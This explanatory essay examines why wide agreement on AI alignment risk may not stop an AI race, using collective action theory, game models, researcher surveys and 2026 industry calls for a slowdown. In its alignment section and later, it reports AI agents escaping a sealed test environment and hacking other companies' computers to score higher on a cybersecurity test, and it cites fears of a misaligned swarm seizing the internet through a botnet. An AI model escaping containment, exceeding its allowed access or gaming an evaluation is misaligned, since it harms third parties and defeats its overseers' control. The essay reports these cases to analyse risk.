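# Collective action problems in AI races: why wide agreement on alignment risk may not prevent disaster

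## The argument and its premises

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Many participants think the technology could escape human control, and in 2026 several of them publicly called for the whole field to slow down. According to one argument, this agreement may not prevent a disaster. Developers may keep going because each expects the others to, and a few who refuse to stop may be enough to undo the caution of the rest. The argument combines the collective action problem, an old idea from economics, with a newer claim about what powerful AI systems could do if they pursued the wrong goals.

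### Alignment and the race

The race is over general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Engineers train such a system rather than write out its behavior line by line. During training, a computer adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's output scores well on some measure. The measure is only a proxy for what the engineers want, and a system can learn to score well in ways that nobody intended. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped the sealed system in which it was testing them, got online and broken into the computers of other firms, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum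 grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this to score higher on a test of cybersecurity skill.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment risk is the chance that a powerful system pursues other goals and people cannot correct or stop it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish this from misuse, where a person intends the harm, and from the slower damage that AI might do as it spreads through economies and politics. The argument concerns misalignment alone, and it calls the worst result doom: human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by misaligned AI. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would not count as doom if the survivors recovered and stayed in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people could also lose control through disruption alone, without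 any AI system gaining it, and doom does not cover that case either.

A frontier developer is a company or state project able to build AI at or near the highest current level of capability. The few that exist include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which are American or American-owned, and Chinese developers are narrowing the gap. Racing means improving capabilities as fast as possible with some loss of safety, and pacing means slowing down so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this choice as a speed that each firm picks at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a full race), while safety advances at its own steady rate. In their model, danger begins when the most capable system gets ahead of safety. A developer that races while others hold back is defecting, even if it never promised to hold back.

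### A shared fishery

Suppose ten boats fish the same lake. If they all hold back, the fish stock renews itself and each boat earns $20,000 a year. Each boat that fishes hard earns an extra $3,000 but thins the stock, which costs every boat, including itself, $1,000. A skipper therefore gains $2,000 by fishing hard, however many of the other nine do the same. So all ten fish hard, and each gains $3,000, loses $10,000, and earns $13,000 instead of $20,000.

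In game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, the skippers' earnings are payoffs. A payoff measures how much a party values a result, and can include safety or survival as well as money. A best response is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the others do. Fishing hard is a dominant choice because it is the best response to anything the other skippers might do. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. All ten boats fishing hard is an equilibrium, because a single skipper who eased off would earn 11 instead of 13.

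Every skipper on this lake can calculate both the 20 and the 13, yet still fishes hard. In a collective action problem like this one, each party does what is best for itself and so helps bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could have had. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes this from a coordination problem, in which two people who want to meet fail to do so because they went to different cathedrals. Better information would have helped those two people, but it doesn't help the skippers because their interests conflict.

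The classic example is the pasture open to all in Hardin's (1968) *The Tragedy of the Commons*. A herdsman who adds an animal collects nearly the whole gain from it and bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals. The economist Mancur Olson had already made the general claim in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward. He added that this holds "even when there is unanimous agreement" about the common good and how to achieve it. The argument about AI applies this point to a far larger loss.

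Olson exempted small groups from his claim. Their members may well do something for the common good, though usually less than would be best for them all. David Hume made the same point in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. The number of frontier developers is closer to two than to a thousand. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalled that later writers called Olson's claim the "zero contribution thesis", and her own research was evidence against a sweeping reading of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits her with showing that groups sometimes manage a shared resource well without state regulation or private ownership if certain conditions hold, including reliable information.

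The answer changes if the stock is so low that a single boat fishing hard would wipe it out for good. If nine skippers hold back, the tenth now does best by holding back too, because he would gain an extra 3 this year but lose his living in every later year. If another boat is already fishing hard, the fish are lost anyway and he may as well take what he can. There are therefore two equilibria, one where everyone holds back and one where everyone fishes hard, and a skipper's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Fudenberg and Koh find something comparable for AI. In their model, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, racing and pacing are both equilibria when the risk is intermediate, and pacing is the only equilibrium when the risk is high. Much of the disagreement about AI races is over which version of the lake they resemble.

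### The four premises

Suppose, then, that most frontier developers agree that alignment risk is real. Doom follows if four further things are true:

1. Some capable developers go on racing anyway.
2. Nobody stops them.
3. Alignment is not solved and adopted before they reach dangerous systems.
4. Such a system, misaligned, causes doom.

The first premise holds even if only a minority of developers keep racing, so long as they have the chips, money and skill to reach the frontier. It also holds if every developer would like to stop but none dares to. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described roughly that position in a July 2026 petition, which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

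"Nobody" in the second premise covers rival companies, governments and treaties. Hardin's remedy for his herdsmen was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes, which people grumble about but pay. Drug companies face something similar. They compete hard and gain a great deal from reaching the market first, but Grey and Segerie note that they seldom race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can refuse a drug and courts can punish its maker. AI companies faced much less of this in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues described most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to write parts of it into law. The largest obstacle may be international. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

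The third premise can come true in two ways. Researchers may fail to find a method that works in time, or they may find one that the holdouts decline to use because of its alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. A solution that only the careful developers adopt does not remove the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that year that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

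The fourth premise is needed because "dangerous" in the third means only that a system could defeat human attempts to correct or stop it. It remains open whether a misaligned system with that ability would use it, and whether it would succeed. Its goals might be odd but harmless, or people might catch it early. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July were misaligned in the plain sense, but the company paused some of its training and humans stayed in control.

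### How the premises combine

All four premises have to hold together, so their probabilities multiply. Each probability is conditional on the premises before it: the figure for the second is the chance that nobody stops the holdouts, given that there are holdouts, and so on down the list. In symbols,

P(doom by this route, given agreement) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

If each of the four premises is 90% likely, the product is about 66%. If each is 70% likely, the product is about 24%, so someone who finds every premise more probable than not, at 70%, should think the conclusion improbable. If the premises are equally likely, each must be above 84% before doom becomes more likely than not. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A 24% chance of human extinction would still be appalling, and most people would go to great lengths to avoid it, but it falls short of the argument's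 conclusion that doom is likely.

The same arithmetic is encouraging, because weakening any one premise makes the disaster much less likely. If three premises stay at 90% and the fourth drops to 50%, the combined probability falls from 66% to about 36%. A treaty with real enforcement would weaken a premise, and so would a cheap alignment method that even reckless developers had reason to use.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises requires care because the premises depend on one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would probably shorten the time available to solve the alignment problem and draw effort away from safety research. The third premise is therefore more likely if the first two hold, and multiplying estimates made for each premise in isolation will probably give too low a figure. The dependence can also help, because a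 slowdown that weakens the first premise leaves more time to work on alignment and so weakens the third.

The product also covers only one route to doom. Doom could occur if most developers saw no danger, or if all of them moved slowly and still made a mistake. The total risk is therefore at least as large as the product.

### What the argument does not need

This argument differs from the complaint that nobody in the industry takes the risk seriously, though people often confuse the two. That complaint had become hard to sustain by September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed some form of restraint, as *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reported. Warnings would help if developers were ignorant of the risk, but in a collective action problem they have already heard the warnings and lack a way to bind one another. Their beliefs still matter,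 because developers who agree that the risk is real may not agree that it is large, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the size of the risk determines whether firms that care only about profit will pace themselves.

The argument also does not require anyone to act in bad faith. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that not building it would deprive humanity of the benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers. A reader may doubt his judgment or motives, but the four premises do not depend on whether he is sincere.

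Bad motives would make matters worse, and companies have knowingly sold deadly products before. Grey and Segerie cite the tobacco industry and the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode when it was hit from behind. But the executives in those cases were not the ones at risk. In an AI disaster, the developers would die or lose control of their future along with everyone else, so even a selfish developer has a strong reason to be careful. The argument has to explain why this reason might not be strong enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers one explanation. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whether they win or lose the race. The shared loss therefore cancels out when each player compares its options, leaving only the fear of coming second. The players then race as if there were no danger, however large it is. In Fudenberg and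 Koh's model, firms also share the catastrophe, but they slow down when the risk is high.

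## What people agree on about AI risk

The argument supposes that most frontier developers agree that alignment risk is real. When people speak of agreement about AI risk, though, they may mean any of five things:

1. The risk exists.
2. It is roughly this large.
3. Everyone should slow down.
4. We will slow down if the others do.
5. We have bound ourselves to slow down.

A person can accept one of these and reject the next. Two researchers who both believe in the risk may put it at 0.1% and 50%. A skipper on the crowded lake may want all ten boats to ease off, yet fish hard once the other nine have done so. Someone who would hold back if the others did may still have promised nothing, and a promise binds only if breaking it would leave them worse off than keeping it, as when an inspector would notice and a court would impose a large fine. Only a binding commitment by enough developers would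 remove the collective action problem. There is less evidence for the items further down the list.

### Agreement that nobody can see

Developers who are all willing to slow down together may still race if they don't know that the others are willing too. Suppose two developers would each rather pause than race if the other pauses. Each gets a payoff of 10 if both pause, 4 if both race, 8 if it races while the other pauses, and 0 if it pauses alone. If a developer believes the other will pause with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from pausing and 8q + 4(1 − q) from racing, so pausing is better only if q is above two thirds.

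Now suppose both are worried about the risk, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other is. An unworried developer would race in any case, so each puts q at 50% at most. Each then expects no more than 5 from pausing against 6 from racing, and races. Each ends up with 4, but would have had 10 if both had paused.

Telling each chief executive the truth in private would not help. Suppose an employee who has worked for both tells each of them, in confidence, that the other is worried too. Each now knows that the other is worried, but assumes that the other doesn't know the same about them. Each therefore expects the other to race, for the reason just given, and races too. They lack common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public statement signed by both can create it. Pausing together then becomes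 an equilibrium, although racing together remains one too. If racing is the best choice whatever the others do, as in the first version of the lake example, a public statement doesn't give anyone a reason to pause.

AI companies show signs of such a gap between private and public views. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that executives choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

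### How large researchers think the risk is

People in AI have publicly acknowledged the risk for years. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts that in May 2023 many of the best-known people in the field signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. The statement did not include a probability or a call to slow down.

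The largest source of probability estimates is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It published its newest round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts mainly asked how likely future advances in AI were to end in "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the 2023 round. The mean answer was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51%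 of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These figures only roughly estimate the risk of disaster from misalignment. The question set no deadline, and it would also cover a group of people using AI to kill everyone else, which is misuse. Nine in ten researchers did not reply, so those who did may be unusually worried or unusually calm. Staff at frontier companies, whom the argument is mainly about, are probably underrepresented because their companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

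The same survey shows that people who believe the risk is serious disagree about how fast AI should be developed. AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Even if everyone who chose a slower pace had also put the risk at 10% or more, about a third of the people with estimates that high did not want a slowdown. Far more respondents wanted more AI safety research (72%) than wanted a slowdown.

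More recent polls are small. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026, after that summer's incidents. Almost 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll, with those who favored stopping added to those who favored slowing. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error for 103 answers would be about ten percentage points, so the 40% is not clearly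 different from AI Impacts' 34%.

People close to the technology have given similar estimates, though for different events. Amodei has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10% to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade was above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

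A "catastrophe" in surveys about AI risk may not threaten anyone's survival. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if the world carried on as usual. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a bad year of cyberattacks could cause that.

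### Calls for everyone to slow down

Researchers who agree on a danger may still disagree on the remedy. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers were split over whether regulators should set "red lines" that developers may not cross, though almost all wanted more transparency.

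In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed, but Altman and Amodei did not. Most signatories were asking others to stop, since they were not building frontier AI themselves.

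*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition, has 1,386 signatories who work at frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time", and that countries as well as companies face pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin, and none of them promised to join one.

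Some signatories' comments go further than the statement itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. All of them commented in a personal capacity, so their signatures did not commit their companies to slowing down.

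### The September essay and the replies

Amodei argued more directly for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

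Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. It would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee to check whether the company kept its safety promises and to report incidents. This makes a future speed limit easier to verify, but it is not itself a limit. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on how fast they may go, with government help where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that, in the second step, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He was therefore willing to slow down to a limited extent if others did, but he ruled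 out a halt to training.

Three of his rivals replied within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied first, saying "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a product is different from slowing research, and a developer can lose control of a system that the public has never used. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running a model that OpenAI had never released.

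Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and he promised to admit outside evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. The next day he wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need legislation or an exemption from antitrust law to begin, as The Indian Express reported. He did not say how much OpenAI would slow down, or whether it would do so if a rival did not.

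Hassabis was more guarded. He wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction and that "the details need working through". He then referred to Google DeepMind's proposal for a standards body, which would design tests for frontier models and work with federal agencies. Neither remark committed the company to a slower pace.

After that Saturday, each of the four could be sure that the others had at least professed concern. In the two-developer example, this information lets both pause. But a developer who meant to race could have written the same posts. It would earn 8 by racing against a rival who paused and only 4 against one who raced, so it too would want its rival to expect a joint slowdown. A promise to admit evaluators is better evidence, because a company with something to hide would be more reluctant to make it.

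### Those who do not agree

The US administration did not join in. The day after the essay, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. He answered that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He said that guardrails were possible, but that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. These are separate objections. If the feared events won't happen, there is no reason to slow down, but a country that thinks the winner takes everything might race even if it believes in the danger.

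China's official press was also hostile. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

Much of the dissent within the industry was about motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, it would show they were trying to shape regulation in their own favor. A week earlier, Nvidia head Jensen Huang had argued that AI companies were playing up security problems to sell the solutions. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, called those seeking to coordinate a cartel. Karpf (2026), a critic of the companies, still agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial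 incentives drive a race to the bottom, but concluded that the industry should not be the one to police it.

### A trap or an ordinary disagreement

The AI race may not be a collective action problem. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) suggested that everyone might privately think the race was madness while nobody wanted to be the one urging caution. Matthew Barnett disputed this in a comment, drawing on a model by the economist Chad Jones that weighs faster growth in living standards against a one-time chance of extinction. The best policy in such a model is to push AI forward until a further step would add more expected harm than benefit.

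Barnett argued that developers already weigh nearly the same risks and benefits as society does. A disaster would harm them too, and benefits such as higher incomes and earlier cures would spread far beyond the company that developed the technology first. If developers continue, Barnett concluded, they must think the risk is smaller than their critics do, or value the benefits more. That would be a dispute about facts and values, which an agreement to hold back together would not resolve.

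Another commenter replied that companies care about being ahead of their competitors as well as about the total risk and benefit, because their position can decide whether they make huge profits or go bankrupt. For example, suppose there are two developers, and each one that races brings each of them a benefit worth 2 and an expected harm worth 4. Neither will race, because it would lose 2 by doing so, and Barnett is right in this case. Now suppose that a developer who races alone also takes business worth 5 from its rival.

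| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 2 − 4 − 5 = −7 |
| Race | 2 − 4 + 5 = 3 | 4 − 8 = −4 |

Each developer now does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up at −4 when they could have had 0, even though they agree on every number in the table. Barnett's conclusion therefore holds only if the prize for beating a rival is small compared with the benefits and harms that everyone shares. In the same discussion, he argued that most technology executives want ordinary profit and market share rather than power over their enemies, but one company gains market share by taking it from another.

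Barnett also proposed a test of whether AI companies wanted to slow down. If they wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they would lobby for measures that slowed everyone, and meanwhile go as fast as they could. He knew of no such lobbying at the time, and took this as a sign that the companies did not want to go much slower.

By late 2026 Anthropic was doing much of what he had described. In early June it called for a slowdown or suspension of development. In September Amodei asked for regulation of all American frontier companies because it would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). He also sought an antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss joint limits on speed (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In November he published *We Must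 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation. OpenAI comes closer to passing than it did in 2025 because Altman welcomed federal requirements, though safety requirements need not limit speed. Musk's expectation that research would carry on as before does not pass.

The test is also easier to pass than Barnett may have intended. A company might lobby for limits on everyone because the rules would burden its smaller competitors, as *The American Conservative* alleges, and from outside this would look much the same as lobbying by a company caught in a collective action problem. Barnett also asked about lobbying for slower progress internationally, which is the most heavily qualified part of Amodei's plan.

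Barnett's account fits earlier years rather well. Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By his own account, he didn't support a pause then because of this judgment about the facts, and he began asking for limits on everyone after it changed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the researchers who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried, which is again a difference in beliefs. The quarrel between Anthropic and the White House is also partly about beliefs. An enforceable agreement could reassure Amodei that Altman would slow down too, but it would give Trump no reason to think the danger was real.

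## What kind of game an AI race is

If OpenAI made a binding promise to slow down, Anthropic would follow only if it preferred a joint slowdown to racing alone. People who study AI races disagree about whether companies and states have that preference. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting about letting AI systems design their own successors. Some participants saw a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody went ahead but each party does better by going ahead, while others argued that this was the wrong game.

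### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony

Two developers can each hold back or race, so each faces four possible results: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. How a developer ranks these results determines which game it is in.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer most prefers to race while the others hold back, then for everyone to hold back, then for everyone to race, and least prefers to hold back while the others race. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers two suspects in separate cells a deal that makes confessing the better choice for each, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed. The first version of the ten-skipper lake example was a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out that players can end up with the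 bad result knowing only their own payoffs.

In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, joint restraint is the best outcome for each player and holding back alone is still the worst. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry. Like the lake with a dangerously low stock, the game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both chase hares. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2003) sees the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit, which makes it a question of trust.

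In a harmony game, each side does best by holding back, whatever its rival does, so both sides racing is not an equilibrium and neither needs a promise from the other. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) gives the example of eating sand, which the whole world avoids because almost nobody would gain by it.

### One race at different levels of risk

The same race can be any of these games. Suppose a developer values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, so e measures how much a developer loses when the rival wins instead. Joint restraint is worth c. The probability of disaster is p if one side races and q if both do. One developer's expected payoffs are then:

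| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | c | (1 − p)(1 − e) |
| Race | 1 − p | (1 − q)(1 − e/2) |

The factor 1 − e/2 is the average of 1 and 1 − e, because the two racers win equally often. Suppose c is 0.8 and e is 0.6, which makes a rival's safe success worth 0.4. The columns of the next table differ only in the risk.

| | p = q = 0.1 | p = q = 0.3 | p = 0.3, q = 0.7 |
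|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Race alone | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Both race | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hold back alone | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |

At a risk of 10%, a developer whose rival waits gets 0.9 by racing and 0.8 by waiting. If the rival races, the developer gets 0.63 by racing and 0.36 by waiting. Racing is better in either case, so both developers race and get 0.63 each, though each would have gotten 0.8 if both had waited.

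At a 30% risk, the payoff from racing alone is only 0.7, so a developer that trusts its rival to wait will wait too. But if the rival races, racing is still better than waiting (0.49 versus 0.28). Both will wait only if each is at least 68% sure that the other will.

In the last column, two racers are much more dangerous than one, which could happen if each skipped safety tests to keep up with the other. If the other side races, racing now yields a payoff of 0.21 and waiting yields 0.28, so waiting is better in every case.

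The temptation to race alone disappears once p is above 1 − c, which is 20% here, but the reason to race against another racer disappears only if a second racer adds enough danger of its own. If p and q are equal, a higher risk shrinks both payoffs in the right-hand column of the first table by the same proportion, so racing remains the best response to racing whether the risk is 30%, 60% or 99%. A greater perceived risk can therefore change the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt without removing the bad equilibrium in which both race.

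A greater risk does make that equilibrium easier to leave. If p and q are both 21%, each developer must be 96% sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. The threshold falls to 33% when p and q are both 50%, and to about 4% when they are both 90%. Developers who believed the risk was 90% could still get stuck in a race, but only if each was almost certain that the other would not hold back.

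The relation between p and q matters as much as their size. If each project had an independent chance of causing disaster, waiting would be the best choice in every case once p passed 43%. If the first system to arrive prevented the second from running, the second project would add little danger, so p and q would be close. With p at 10% and q at 60%, each developer wants to race only if the other doesn't, which game theorists call chicken.

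Developers may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one thinks it is 10% and the other 30%, and each knows the other's view. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would wait if the first did, but it can work out that the first won't, so it races too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game of this form, in which a single player with a dominant reason to defect is enough to produce a result that both dislike. If the American government thinks the risk is small, it could draw a worried China into a race this way, and the reverse is equally possible.

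The gains from cooperation, as well as risk, can change the game. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that AI competition between the United States and China is a stag hunt, partly because the two countries can gain more from cooperating than from working alone. In the example, larger gains from cooperation mean a higher c, the value of joint restraint. If c were 0.95, a risk of 10% would already be enough to make racing alone unattractive.

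### Grace's case against the arms race

Grace, who works at AI Impacts, began with an ordinary arms race. Two players each own goods worth 10. Building weapons costs 1, and a player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns. A player who builds alone gains 9, and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 1. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

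She then considered a "suicide race", in which whatever the players build destroys everything. Building yields −11 and doing nothing against a builder yields −10, so nobody has a reason to build. In an intermediate version, there is a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds. Building alone yields −1 on average and building against a builder yields −6, while doing nothing against a builder still yields −10. Each player does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt.

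The 50% was only an illustration. With Grace's other numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45%, a stag hunt between 45% and 90%, and harmony above 90%. She gave the median surveyed researcher's estimate of the risk as 5% to 10%, which would make AI an arms race after all. But these payoffs make the loss from extinction no larger than the gain from a successful conquest, and she warned that she had made up all the parameters. If each player lost 90 instead of 10 from destruction, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma only at risks below 9%.

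She also doubted that racing is always the best response to a rival that races. In one of her models, the players divide their effort between safety and speed, and misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. A player facing an all-out racer still does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival and makes the rival's victory much safer. A friend objected that the rival might not use the research, in which case the slow player would have given up the race without making anyone safer.

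In Time in 2023, Katja Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he fears Bob will, and he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can behave as if they were in a race even when their interests do not make it one. The speed of AI companies therefore doesn't prove that they are in a race, though many people take it as proof. In Grace's analogy, cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Since the horses may contain soldiers, the other cities' hurry is a poor reason for a city to pull one in.

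This is a good answer to someone who infers the payoffs from the behavior, but it doesn't settle which game the developers are in, and the remedy depends on that. If racing is a mistake whatever the others do, better information about the danger should be enough to stop it. In a stag hunt, a developer that races because its rivals are racing isn't making a mistake, so it could accept everything she says about the danger and keep racing.

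### How much risk removes the temptation

Hunter Ash argued on social media in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but in his view building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, and a country that doesn't build one has nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

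A philosophy teacher answered him in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The model has two sides, each with an even chance of winning if both build. Only the winner's system matters, because it can defeat or prevent any later one. If nobody builds, both sides get zero. Let W be the gain from winning with an aligned system and D the loss from doom. Racing alone is tempting only while the probability of doom is below

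W / (W + D).

Above that level, the game is a stag hunt. Ash's cutoff of 50% is right if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is 9 times as bad, the cutoff is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%. In the worked example, doom is 0.8 worse than joint restraint and winning is 0.2 better, so doom is 4 times as bad and the cutoff is 20%, as before.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10% of an AI disaster. By their own estimates, an agreement not to build superintelligence should be feasible, at least in the game theorist's sense that neither side would gain by breaking it. Such a treaty would need verification so that each side could be sure the other was complying, but with that assurance it would not need punishments.

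The formula does not include how bad it is to lose, so, as the author concludes, Ash's fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear could still stop two rivals from reaching an agreement that would suit both, because the more each fears losing, the surer it must be that the other will pause. Suppose the probability of doom is 20% and doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, pausing is the better choice for each side only if it is at least 44% sure that the other will pause. If losing is five times as bad, each side must be at least 71% sure.

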